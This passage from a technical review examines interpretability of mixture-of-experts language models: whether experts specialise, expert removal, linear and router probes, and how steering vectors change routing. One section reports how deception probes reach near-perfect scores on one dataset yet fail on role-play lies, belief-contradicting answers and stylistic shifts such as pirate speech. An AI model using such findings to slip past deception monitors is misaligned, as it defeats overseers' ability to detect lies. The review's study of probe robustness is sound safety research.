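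On most prompts, the expert ranked first or elsewhere in the top eight of the layer's 64 experts. Ranking first is good evidence, but a lower rank in the top eight is much weaker evidence, because only eight experts run on each token and any selected expert with a positive contribution is automatically in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the expert went unselected about 80% of the time.

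This supports the output claim, although it concerns single words rather than concepts such as honesty. A closer test would measure how much of an expert's output lies along a concept direction taken from a probe or a difference in means. The paper calls the attribution causal, but the researchers did not remove the expert, so the result doesn't show whether other experts or later layers would have compensated for its absence.

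Herbst and colleagues also measured how far each expert's tokens differ from the average for its layer. They grouped the vocabulary into clusters of related tokens and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They did this separately for the tokens an expert receives and the tokens it promotes. With 5,000 clusters, three OLMoE experts scored as follows:

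| Expert | Tokens received | Tokens promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Closes LaTeX brackets (layer 15) | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games (layer 14) | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names (layer 9) | 0.176 | 0.130 |

The role-playing expert runs mostly on common words such as "and" and "of", but promotes words such as "dungeon" and "spell". The tokens an expert receives are therefore a poor guide to what it adds to the residual stream. The router may still be sensitive to the subject despite this expert's low score for tokens received, because the score doesn't account for context and these common words often occur in text about games.

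The paper also argues that experts must be narrow specialists because the scores are higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. This is weak evidence because merging clusters can never increase the divergence, so finer clusters should give higher scores for almost any expert that differs from the average.

### Selection can follow from geometry

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* questions whether selection tells us anything about the experts themselves. Because the router is linear, any two hidden states h and h′ satisfy

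‖Rh − Rh′‖ ≤ ‖R‖ ‖h − h′‖

where ‖R‖ is the largest singular value of R. Similar states therefore get similar logits and usually the same experts. (The paper uses a tighter version of this bound, which measures distance mainly along the directions in which hidden states vary most.) The inequality holds for any matrix, including a router with random weights. If chemistry texts have similar hidden states, they will tend to share experts even if those experts have learned nothing about chemistry.

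The paper tested this with 100 sequences of web text and 100 of mathematical text in five models. Sequences with more similar hidden states used more similar experts. Pairs of sequences from different sources had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same source, which is enough to explain why different domains appear to have different experts. According to the abstract, similar hidden states are also necessary for similar expert use, but this doesn't follow, since states that differ only in their router-blind component have identical router logits.

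The output claim could still be true, because each expert trains on the tokens it receives, and even an arbitrary division of tokens could lead experts to learn different things. But the argument means that a high selection rate alone is not evidence that an expert has learned the concept.

The penalty for uneven load also affects which concepts can influence selection. Suppose the hidden states in a batch share a component μ and differ by terms that average to zero, so that hₜ = μ + ξₜ for token t. The paper uses a simplified penalty, the squared distance between the average softmax output and an equal share of 1/N for each of N experts. When the logits are small,

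softmax(z)ᵢ ≈ 1/N + (zᵢ − z̄)/N

where z̄ is the mean logit. Averaging over the batch cancels the ξₜ terms and leaves only the effect of μ. Writing mᵢ for the i-th entry of Rμ and m̄ for the mean of these entries, the penalty is approximately

(1/N²) Σᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)²

The penalty is zero only if μ adds the same amount to every logit, in which case μ has no effect on routing. For example, if there are two experts and μ adds 0.4 to one logit and nothing to the other, the experts' average shares are about 0.6 and 0.4 and the penalty is 0.02. Training can reduce the penalty to zero by adjusting the router so that μ adds the same amount to both logits.

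Which directions count as shared depends on the batch. If every text in a small batch is about chemistry, μ includes the chemistry direction and the penalty pushes the router to ignore it. The paper suggests this may explain an earlier finding that models balanced over small batches lose their specialisation by topic. The derivation considers only the penalty, but the router also has to help predict the next token, so it should suppress shared directions only partly. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained with such a penalty, the later routers respond weakly to the most widely shared direction. Two models trained without the penalty did not show this pattern, but they also used a different optimiser.

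Expert selection also varies in ways that have little to do with subject matter. One study took solutions by 60 models to 30 competition maths problems and compared which experts the solutions activated in three MoE models. For each solution, the comparison included the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of expert use. Solutions to the same problem by different models had an overlap of about 60%, no higher than solutions to different problems by the same model. The way a solution is written seems to affect selection at least as much as the problem it solves. But all the texts were competition maths, so the result doesn't rule out experts for maths in general.

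The router can also select different experts when the model processes a prompt than when it generates an answer. In the later layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model processed them, but the overlap fell as the model generated its answer to the question. Experts chosen by their selection rates on prompts may therefore be the wrong ones for steering the answer.

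### Strengthening and weakening experts

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, looked for experts that improve performance in a domain when the router gives them more weight. They used gradients to estimate how much each token in a set of questions affects the loss, and called the top 15% to 50% domain-specific and the rest common. An expert's score is

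a × (s − c)

where a is how often the expert is active in the domain, s is the share of its tokens that are domain-specific, and c is the share that are common.

One paper identified the expert with the highest score for maths in each of ten models, from 3.8 to 120 billion parameters, and multiplied its router weight by 3. Each model then answered a tenth of the maths questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracy improved in all ten, by 3% to 45%, and the paper concludes that each has at least one maths expert.

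That conclusion is too strong. The score uses only maths text, so it cannot distinguish a maths expert from one that processes important words in any subject. Since most tokens are common by definition, s − c will often be negative, and then experts that seldom run tend to score higher. For example, an expert that runs on 10% of tokens, 40% of them domain-specific, scores −0.02, and ranks below one that runs on 1% of tokens, only 20% of them domain-specific, which scores −0.006. The comparisons were with the unmodified model, fine-tuning and another steering method, RICE, so they do not show what strengthening a random expert would do.

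The paper's further tests also fit poorly with its interpretation. On biology questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 76.4% unmodified, 73.6% with the top 5 experts strengthened, 73.3% with the top 10, and 78.7% with the top 20. If the ranking had found the biology experts, strengthening the top few should have helped most. With 20 experts, multiplying their weights by 10 gave 77.0%, and so did multiplying the weights by 0.1, which weakens the experts.

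The largest gain on MMLU-Pro was in chemistry, where GPT-OSS-120B went from 50.2% to 79.2%. But RICE reached 78.0% and fine-tuning 79.8%. Three very different methods gave almost the same gain, so the unmodified model's low score may have been due to something other than weak chemistry, perhaps the format or length of its answers.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, distinguished domain experts from driver experts. Domain experts are those that the router selects often and with high certainty in a domain. To find driver experts, the researchers perturbed the router logits and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. They then multiplied the logits of each group by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8, which strengthens or weakens an expert if its logit is positive. On a test of recognising emotions in television dialogue, accuracy changed as follows:

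| Intervention | Mixtral | DeepSeek-MoE | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 60.8% | 61.3% |
| Domain experts strengthened | 54.6% | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| Domain experts weakened | 44.1% | 55.3% | 54.2% |
| Driver experts strengthened | 56.9% | 64.4% | 64.3% |
| Driver experts weakened | 43.1% | 51.5% | 50.3% |

On maths word problems, weakening the driver experts lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 3 points for the domain experts. The maths results for strengthening the two groups are identical to four decimal places in all three models, so they can't be used to tell the groups apart. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, no intervention changed accuracy by much more than 2 points.

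Hu and colleagues' results are better evidence than Do and colleagues', because strengthening and weakening the experts had opposite effects. They also suggest that direct intervention identifies influential experts better than selection does. But Hu and colleagues did not report how weakening the emotion experts affected maths, or how weakening the maths experts affected emotion. The experts may therefore be important for many tasks, so the results support only half of the removal claim.

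### Removing experts

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether selection statistics predict the effect of removing an expert. They ranked the experts running on a token by measures such as how often the router selects each one across a body of text. They removed the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked experts separately and compared the increase in loss. Across four measures, five layers and three models, none of the 60 comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple tests. Even the gate weight on the token itself predicted the effect only in the last layer of OLMoE.

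Redundancy among experts probably explains much of this. OLMoE has 16 layers, and removing seven of the eight active experts from any one of the layers tested among the first ten raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss). Removing just two from the last layer raised it by 0.155 nats. These are averages over Wikipedia text, so an individual expert could still matter a lot for a rare concept.

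*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested the removal claim more directly on Command A+, Cohere's 218-billion-parameter model. For each of six subjects, the researchers chose the 16 experts, out of 128, that were selected most specifically for that subject, and fixed these groups before removing any experts. They counted a group as a module if removing it harmed its own subject more than removing random groups of 16 did, and harmed every other subject at most a third as much as its own.

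| Group | Rise in loss on its own subject | Threshold from random groups | Largest rise on another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) |
| Maths | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given |

The Arabic, Spanish and maths groups met both conditions, but only Arabic still did after allowing for sampling error. Five of the six groups harmed their own subject more than random groups did, so the groups that failed usually did so because they were not selective. The paper suggests that Arabic stands out because it has its own script and vocabulary, while maths and code share computations with other tasks. On small sets of questions, removing the maths group lowered accuracy by 16 points in maths and by 11 points on MMLU-Pro.

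The method may also have made modules harder to find. Salomone and colleagues appear to have defined each group by expert number and blocked the same numbers at every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no particular relation to expert 30 in the next, so a group defined this way could miss an expert that specialises in only one layer.

Removing experts can work for narrower targets. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) located experts for individual facts and switched them off. GLM-4.5-Air then could not answer 69 of 381 questions (18%) in any language, though it could still answer the rest in at least one. Switching off experts located for a different question was only 2 to 3 percentage points more disruptive than switching off random ones, so the located experts seem fairly specific to their facts.

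The relevant unit may also be smaller than an expert. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked neurons across all the routed experts by their importance for code and set the top 10% to zero. Scores on two programming tests fell to 0.4% or less in all six models, while removing the same number of the least important neurons left scores within five points of the original. The least important neurons are a weak control, and the result does not show that the code neurons serve only code. But if these neurons are spread over many experts that also do other work, switching off whole experts to remove a behaviour will remove much else too.

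## Linear probes on the residual stream and on the router

The linear probing method used on dense models works on MoE models without modification, because the probe reads the residual stream, which has the same width and coordinates for every token, whichever experts wrote to it. The probe's accuracy depends on whether those experts' outputs represent a concept in compatible ways.

### One probe for many experts

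The residual stream is a sum and the probe is linear, so the probe's score is also a sum, with one term for each component that has written to the stream. If w is the vector of probe weights, the routed experts in one layer contribute

w·y = Σᵢ gᵢ (w·Eᵢ(h)), with i running over the selected experts.

Each selected expert adds to the score its gate weight times the dot product of w and the expert's output. Calculating the score doesn't require a record of which experts ran. The probe succeeds if the total over all components is reliably higher for texts with the property than for texts without it.

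A single linear probe can work even if experts write the concept along different directions. Suppose that expert 1 adds (1, 0) to the stream when a statement is false, expert 2 adds (0, 1), and neither adds anything when the statement is true. A probe with weights (1, 1) and a threshold of 0.5 detects false statements from both experts. The probe fails only if the directions conflict. If expert 2 added (−1, 0) instead, true statements would lie at the origin, between two groups of false ones, and no single linear boundary could separate true from false. Such a conflict is unlikely by chance, because two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions are almost at right angles.

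A more likely problem is that tokens form clusters by expert. Experts also add information unrelated to the concept, so tokens that pass through expert 1 may sit at a fixed offset from those that pass through expert 2. Training can make w less sensitive to this offset if both clusters contain labelled examples of both classes. But if most of the false statements in the training set concern geography, and the router sends geography to particular experts, the probe may learn to detect the offset of those experts and miss false statements about medicine. A probe on a dense model can also confuse a topic with a concept, but in an MoE model the offset can change abruptly when the router switches experts. A difference-in-means vector is more prone to this problem than logistic regression because it includes the whole offset.

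### Moral content in OLMoE and a dense model

OLMo-2 1B is a fairly close dense counterpart to OLMoE from the same developer. OLMoE has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion per token, while OLMo-2 1B has 1.5 billion and uses them all. Both have 16 layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on both models to distinguish sentences with moral content from matched neutral ones. One pair contrasted an employee who reports her company's illegal dumping with one who reports its quarterly earnings.

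The best probe reached 99.0% accuracy in each model, at layer 13 of OLMoE and layer 12 of OLMo-2. The test set had 96 sentences, so each probe made one error, and the task was too easy to reveal a small difference. In the first four layers, accuracy was 79% to 86% in OLMoE and 94% to 97% in OLMo-2. The gap could be a real disadvantage for OLMoE, but the paper attributes the OLMoE range to ordinary layer probes in one passage and to probes on single experts in another.

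A companion study, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), trained six probes on each model, one for each category in a psychological theory of morality (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty). All six reached 100% at their best layer in both models, again on very small test sets. The angles between the probe directions are more informative. The average cosine similarity between directions was 0.22 to 0.27 in the dense model, depending on the layer, and 0.22 to 0.29 in OLMoE. In both models, the directions for care and sanctity clustered together most consistently. Routing therefore doesn't seem to have changed how these concepts relate to one another, although each direction came from only 64 training sentences.

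Reblitz-Richardson also looked for specialised experts by bypassing the router, running all 64 experts in every layer on each sentence's average hidden state, and training a probe on each expert's output. Of the 1,024 probes, 1,020 exceeded 75% accuracy, and the lowest accuracy at layer 14 was 84%. Nearly every expert's output evidently retains moral information. It is less clear whether the experts write it along a common direction. A probe could already decode the property from the input, which was the same for every expert, and Alain and Bengio's untrained network shows that even random features can preserve such information. A more direct test would be to train a probe on one expert's output and apply it to another's.

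The probes did tolerate less noise in OLMoE than in OLMo-2. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise of five sizes, from 0.1 to 10, to the hidden states and recorded the smallest size at which accuracy fell below 60%. The average over layers was 0.92 for OLMoE and 3.81 for OLMo-2, a 4.2-fold difference (one figure caption gives 5.1). The paper attributes this to the MoE layers, each of which averages the outputs of eight experts and so adds only a small vector to the stream. On average, the outputs of OLMoE's MoE layers varied 74 times less across texts than those of the dense feed-forward networks. But averaging eight unrelated outputs of equal size would reduce their variation by a factor of only √8, or about 2.8. Most of the 74-fold gap must have other causes, and the two models also differ in training data, training length and hyperparameters.

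The result also depends on how the noise is scaled, because noise of a fixed size disturbs small activations more than large ones. When the companion study scaled the noise to the size of each layer's activations, the gap for its six probes shrank from about 2.3-fold to 1.2-fold. The smaller figure is a better measure of how robustly the models encode the concept, and it suggests that the MoE model is only slightly worse.

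### Truth probes and model size

Moral content is easy to detect. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) used far more data on a harder task, telling true statements from false ones. They took factual statements from a knowledge base and made a false version of each by swapping the answer, for example by changing a person's military branch from the United States Army to the Marine Corps. They trained a logistic regression on the last token's activations, with up to a million labels, and tested it on 36,000 statements.

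Their measure of error is 1 − AUROC. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen example of one class a higher score than a randomly chosen example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In each family of dense models, the error with the most labels fell roughly as a power of model size:

E(N) = A N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each family. Wu and Wei could thus ask which size of dense model an MoE model resembles. Two of their five MoE models belong to families with a fitted line:

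| MoE model | Measured error | Dense line at total size | Dense line at active size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 0.044 | 0.028 (34.7 billion) | 0.089 (3 billion) |
| Gemma-4 26B-A4B | 0.071 | 0.056 (25.8 billion) | 0.131 (4 billion) |

Each model does better than a dense model with its active parameter count would, and worse than one with its total parameter count. Solving each family's equation for N gives equivalent dense sizes of about 13 billion parameters for the Qwen model and 15 billion for the Gemma model. Parameters that don't run on a given token therefore seem to help make truth readable, presumably because they run on other tokens and let the model store more facts.

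The Qwen estimate is the less certain of the two. Its line comes from dense models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, so the value at 34.7 billion is an extrapolation. A post-trained dense Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters had an error of 0.036, while the line gives 0.032. If the line also underestimates the error at 34.7 billion, the MoE model is closer to a dense model of its total size than it appears.

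The width of the residual stream may also matter. MoE models tend to have narrow streams for their total size, such as 2,048 dimensions in Qwen3-30B-A3B compared with 5,120 in the dense Qwen2.5 32B. Wu and Wei, using a different kind of probe that reads every layer, found that width predicted the truth error of dense models slightly better than parameter count did. Some of the MoE models' disadvantage may therefore come from their narrow streams rather than their experts.

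The other three MoE models had errors of 0.058, 0.070 and 0.092. Kimi-Linear 48B-A3B, the largest of the five, had the worst result, so differences between developers' training methods can outweigh differences in size. Comparisons across model families are therefore a poor way to isolate the effect of the architecture.

### What a matched comparison would hold fixed

High accuracy on one dataset would be weak evidence that deception probes carry over to MoE models, because even in dense models a probe can do well on one kind of deception and fail on others. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four dense Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using answers to factual questions given under system prompts that asked for either honest or deliberately false answers. AUROC on held-out examples was at least 0.998 at every size. The same probes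 scored 0.44 to 0.57 on deception in role-play and 0.15 to 0.75 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

Part of the problem may be that the probes detect a prompt that asks for deception, whether or not the model complies. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. In the two models where Kumar checked these examples separately, the probes detected them just as well as the real lies. Changes of style, such as pirate speech or poetry, also reduced the 27-billion-parameter model's probe to chance. Adding four styles to the training data restored an average AUROC of 0.98 on four other styles.

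Two models that both score 0.999 on the first dataset could therefore differ greatly in how well their probes transfer. A matched test of an MoE model and a dense one would need a second dataset, and preferably several styles, because a new style can change which experts run as well as what those experts output. It would also need the same labels, token position and rule for choosing the layer. The best layer in Kumar's dense models ranged from 31% to 97% of the way through the network, so using the same layer number in both models would bias the comparison against one of them.

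The dense and MoE models should share their training data, number of training tokens, post-training, depth and residual stream width. No single dense model can match an MoE model in both total and active parameters, so the comparison needs two dense models, one matched to each count. OLMoE and OLMo-2 match in depth and width, and roughly in active parameters, but not in training data. Herbst and colleagues matched models by active parameters where they could, but their comparison concerns neurons inside experts, and a concept spread over many neurons can still be easy to read from the residual stream.

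A researcher could also train the probe only on tokens routed to some experts and test it on tokens routed to others, which has no equivalent in a dense model. If accuracy held up, the experts would have to share a format for the concept. A drop in accuracy could come from experts representing the concept in conflicting directions or from a change of subject, since different experts tend to receive different texts. Comparing texts on the same subject would help to distinguish these causes.

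### What a router probe can read

A researcher can also train a probe on the router logits. Such a probe has one weight per expert, which is 128 weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B instead of 2,048. If u is the vector of these weights, its score is

u·z = u·(Rh) = (Rᵀu)·h

This is the score of an ordinary probe on h with weights Rᵀu. Every linear probe on the logits is therefore a linear probe on the router's input, restricted to the router-visible subspace. It can't do better than the best probe on the whole vector when training data is unlimited, but it might when labels are few, because it has fewer weights to fit.

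A probe on the router logits can work even when routing shifts only slightly, because it can add up small shifts across all the logits. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMoE's router has no meaningful preference for moral content, because no expert's average routing probability differed by more than 1.8 percentage points between moral and neutral sentences. But OLMoE has 64 experts, so the average probability is only 1.6%, and a shift of 1.8 points is large for a single expert.

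Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, compared router probes directly with residual-stream probes. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve 330 maths problems, from school word problems to competition questions, and divided its written reasoning into 78,955 segments, mostly sentences or clauses. GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, assigned each segment to one of six behaviours:

- planning, which proposes how to proceed
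- execution, which derives a new result
- restatement, which repeats something without adding to it
- fact, which invokes established knowledge
- reflection, which checks or revises earlier work
- conclusion, which states a result or closes part of the problem

Each token received the label of its segment. The researchers trained the probes on 219 problems, used another 49 to choose the layer and regularisation strength, and tested on the remaining 62. Splitting by problem prevented a probe from scoring well by memorising the wording of a particular solution.

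They measured performance by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the six behaviours, so a rare behaviour counts as much as a common one. Always predicting the most common behaviour gives a macro-F1 of only 0.096, because it scores about 0.58 on that behaviour and zero on the other five. This implies that the most common behaviour covers about 40% of tokens, so always predicting it would be right about 40% of the time.

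| Input to the probe | Numbers per token | Macro-F1, single tokens | Macro-F1, whole segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router logits, layer 12 | 128 | 0.608 | 0.708 |
| Router logits, layers 8–16 | 1,152 | 0.659 | 0.731 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 2,048 | 0.658 | 0.743 |
| Residual stream, layers 8–16, compressed | 1,152 | 0.657 | 0.736 |

Segment scores come from averaging the inputs over each segment before classification. For single tokens, one router layer came within five points of the best residual layer, layer 14. Nine router layers together matched layer 14, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from 0.8 points worse to 1.0 points better.

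The nine-layer router probe had an advantage over the best residual probe because it drew on more layers. To control for this, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream from the same nine layers and reduced each layer to its 128 largest principal components (last row). The result was almost identical to that for the router logits. This control gives both probes the same number of inputs, but the largest principal components may not be the ones that best distinguish behaviours. A probe on all 18,432 uncompressed values might do better than either.

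The control also weakens the case that routers are a special source of information about reasoning, because principal components, which take no account of the router, did equally well. The behaviours may be so widely represented in the residual stream that many low-dimensional projections of it would capture them. Projecting layer 12 onto 128 random directions would show how much of the 0.608 is due to the directions the router learned.

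### Wording and transfer

Reasoning models often begin a check with "Wait" and a plan with "Let me", so a probe could score well by detecting these phrases. Wang and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on the text itself, and gave every classifier neighbouring segments as context. Router features scored 0.709, the model's input embeddings 0.624, weighted word counts 0.566 and position in the solution 0.124. This suggests that the router features contain more information than a list of words does. But word counts and input embeddings are weak representations of text because they ignore word order. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so a good enough text classifier could in principle recover them all.

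They also removed the first five tokens from each segment that had at least six. The score was 0.677 without those tokens, 0.626 with only those tokens, and 0.693 with the full segment. The signal therefore lasts beyond the opening phrase, but it may still depend on it, because attention carries information forward and the hidden state at the tenth token can reflect a "Wait" at the first. Rewriting the openings while keeping the behaviour the same would be a stronger test. The labels do not follow the openings closely, since 29% of reflection segments have no expression of doubt and 13% of execution segments have one.

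The study does not report comparing GPT-5.5's labels with human judgement. Planning and reflection are particularly hard to tell apart when a sentence both expresses doubt and proposes a check. Inconsistent labels would lower the scores of both kinds of probe, so they would affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between the probes.

To test transfer across domains, Wang and colleagues collected 330 solutions from each of six datasets, covering maths, code, science, general knowledge and common sense. They used a different probe, whose only input was how often each expert in four of the layers ran during a segment. It scored 0.701 on new solutions from the same dataset and 0.561 on other domains. The 14-point drop means that some of what the probe learned was specific to a domain, but the score remained far above the 0.096 baseline. There is no matching figure for a residual-stream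 probe, so it is unclear whether routing transfers better or worse than the residual stream.

A simpler method transferred between datasets better for some behaviours than for others. For each behaviour, Wang and colleagues took the ten experts in a layer whose selection rates rose most during that behaviour in one dataset, and ranked segments from another dataset by how often those experts ran. At layer 36 the average AUROC was 0.77, with 0.86 for reflection, 0.81 for conclusion and 0.63 for execution. At layer 12, planning, reflection and conclusion each had six of their ten experts in common across all six datasets. These are associations between selection and behaviour, although the researchers went on to use such experts for steering.

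### Classifying whole prompts by routing

The counts of selected experts can also describe a whole prompt. Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, defines a routing signature as the share of selections that each expert receives in each layer:

s(l, e) = A(l, e) / Σ A(l, e′), with e′ running over all experts in layer l.

Here A(l, e) is the number of times that expert e ran in layer l. In OLMoE, a signature has 1,024 numbers. Signatures do not record token order or router logits.

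Avinash gave an instruction-tuned version of OLMoE 80 prompts, 20 each for code, maths, stories and factual questions, and recorded the routing while the model generated 32 tokens for each. In cross-validation, a logistic regression on the resulting routing signatures correctly identified the type of 74 of the 80 prompts (92.5%), where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy varied by about six points between the five test groups of 16. The average similarity between signatures was 0.84 within a category and 0.62 across categories, and the difference was largest around layer 13.

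The sample is small, but the choice of categories is a bigger weakness. Code and stories use very different words, so a classifier based on word counts would probably also separate them well. The baselines shuffle the expert assignments or select experts at random, so they show only that routing is not random. The paper also wrongly argues that tasks with different hidden states must have different routing. The hidden states could differ only in the router-blind component.

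Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, ran two experiments that controlled the wording more closely. In the first, they compared pairs of sentences that contained the same word, used in either the same sense or different senses. For example, "bank" could mean a lender in both sentences, or a lender in one and a riverside in the other. Because the word is identical, a difference in expert overlap between the two kinds of pair can't come from the word alone. In the second, they kept the rest of the sentence fixed and replaced the word with one of similar or dissimilar meaning. Both experiments gave statistically significant evidence that meaning affects which experts run.

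This is evidence that information about meaning reaches the router, which is all a router probe needs. As with selection rates in general, it doesn't imply that the experts specialise in particular meanings.

Router probes should work less well for language, token identity and position, because the router-blind component carried more information about these in the models Ye and colleagues studied. The reasoning behaviours Wang and colleagues studied are closer to the functional roles that Ye and colleagues associate with the visible component, so the five-point loss at a single layer may be smaller than the loss for most properties. Wang and colleagues, Avinash, and Olson and colleagues tested behaviours, tasks and word senses. The evidence about truth in MoE models comes from the residual stream, where a probe can use both what the router reads and what it doesn't.

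## What a steering vector does inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A steering vector added before an MoE layer changes the hidden state that both the router and the experts receive. The layer's output can then change in three ways: the selected experts process a different input, their gate weights shift, and the router may choose different experts. In a dense layer, only the input to the feed-forward network changes.

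### Separating the three effects

Let h* = h + αv be the steered hidden state. Without steering, the router selects a set of experts S with gate weights gᵢ. With steering, it selects a set S* with gate weights g*ᵢ. The calculation also needs intermediate weights ĝᵢ, which are the weights that the steered logits would give to the original experts if the selection stayed the same. The change in the layer's output is exactly the sum of three terms:

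- Input effect: Σ gᵢ [Eᵢ(h*) − Eᵢ(h)], with i running over S
- Weight effect: Σ (ĝᵢ − gᵢ) Eᵢ(h*), with i running over S
- Replacement effect: Σ g*ᵢ Eᵢ(h*), with i running over S*, minus Σ ĝᵢ Eᵢ(h*), with i running over S

The weight effect and the replacement effect together make up routing drift. If the vector is router-blind at this layer, both are zero and the experts respond as a dense network would. Shared experts contribute only to the input effect, because they run on every token without a gate weight. Changing the weights before the input in this calculation would move some of the total from one term to another without changing the total.

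The vector also stays in the residual stream, so the next layer receives αv plus the three effects. If later layers respond mainly to αv, steering may work even when the routing changes. If they respond more to the experts' outputs, replacing one expert with another could cancel what the vector adds.

### When one expert replaces another

Leaving normalisation aside, the vector changes the router logits from z to z + αr, where r = Rv is the router's response to v. Suppose expert i is selected and expert j is not. Expert j overtakes expert i when zⱼ + αrⱼ > zᵢ + αrᵢ, which rearranges to

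α(rⱼ − rᵢ) > zᵢ − zⱼ

The right-hand side is the gap between the two logits. The left-hand side depends on the difference between the responses, so a vector that raises both logits equally never swaps the two experts. Labzin and colleagues' guarantee covers the worst case, since if every logit moves by less than half the gap, the difference between any two movements can't exceed the gap. The condition also holds for routers with a bias term, which *When Are Experts Misrouted?* includes in the standard design, because the bias changes the gap but not the responses.

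In the earlier example, the layer has logits 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0 and selects two experts. If the router's responses to v are 0, −0.1, +0.1 and 0, expert 3 replaces expert 2 once α passes 0.5, because their logits are 0.1 apart and their responses differ by 0.2.

| α | Logits of experts 1, 2 and 3 | Selected experts | Gate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00, 1.50, 1.40 | 1 and 2 | 0.62, 0.38 |
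| 0.4 | 2.00, 1.46, 1.44 | 1 and 2 | 0.63, 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 2.00, 1.44, 1.46 | 1 and 3 | 0.63, 0.37 |
| 1 | 2.00, 1.40, 1.50 | 1 and 3 | 0.62, 0.38 |

At α = 0.5 the logits of experts 2 and 3 are both 1.45, and whichever is selected has a gate weight of about 0.37. When expert 3 replaces expert 2, the layer's output therefore jumps by 0.37 × [E₃(h*) − E₂(h*)]. Under OLMoE's convention, which takes the softmax before selection, the factor is 0.25. Changes in the gate weights have a tiny effect throughout. At α = 1 the two gate weights are the same as with no steering, but the smaller one now belongs to expert 3 instead of expert 2, so comparing only the sizes of the gate weights would miss the switch.

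Real layers have many more pairs of experts that could swap. Mixtral selects 2 of 8 experts, which gives 12 pairs of a selected and an unselected expert. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128, which gives 960. The first swap happens at the lowest threshold among all these pairs, so models with many small experts probably start to swap at lower steering strengths. Each swap also matters less in such models. The incoming expert starts with the lowest weight in the selected set, and that weight can't exceed 1/k, which is 1/2 in Mixtral and 1/8 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

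GPT-OSS-20B selects four experts and comes close to its limit of a quarter. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that the top expert's weight is on average only 1.1 times that of the fourth, and that the four selected experts together hold just 15% of the router's total probability, compared with 12.5% if the router had no preference. If these figures are accurate, the logits are almost tied and even a weak vector would change which experts are selected. But Zhang and colleagues measured an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.25 between the same model's routing on different requests. Two nearly uniform distributions can't be that far apart, so one of the two measurements is probably wrong.

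### Why the response to steering strength can be uneven

The layer's output changes continuously with α between thresholds and jumps at each threshold. A jump can move the output in the direction opposite to v. Suppose v has length 1, expert 2's output has a component of +1 along v, and expert 3's has a component of −1. When α passes 0.5, expert 3 replaces expert 2, which lowers the layer's output along v by 0.74. This is more than the 0.5 that the vector has added, so slightly stronger steering has the opposite of the intended effect at this token.

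Such reversals may not show up in the model's behaviour. Each token has its own router logits at every layer, so the thresholds are spread over many values of α and the jumps tend to average out over a long text. Average behaviour would change suddenly only if many tokens crossed their thresholds at similar values of α, or if an expert were replaced at one of the few tokens that determine how the answer continues.

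Steered dense models can also change abruptly. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two dense models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, toward six personas, such as humorous and passionate. A language model scored the coherence of the text from 0 to 100. When the vector pushed toward an extreme persona, coherence stayed high at low strengths and then collapsed. One answer, a post in support of a local bookshop, scored 94 without steering, 85 at a strength of α = 1.5 and 19 at α = 2.5. A collapse at high strength is therefore not evidence that experts have been replaced. MMLU accuracy changed by at most 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the text was incoherent, so a stable MMLU score doesn't show that a steered model still writes coherently.

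### How drift reaches later layers

At a later layer m, the router logits change by Rₘd, where d is the total difference between the steered and unsteered streams at that point. This difference includes αv and the changes it caused in the outputs of the layers in between. Replacing an expert also contributes to d, which can push another token past a routing threshold in a later layer. Attention carries the difference to other positions, so unsteered tokens may change experts too. Later layers can also cancel part of d, so it doesn't necessarily grow.

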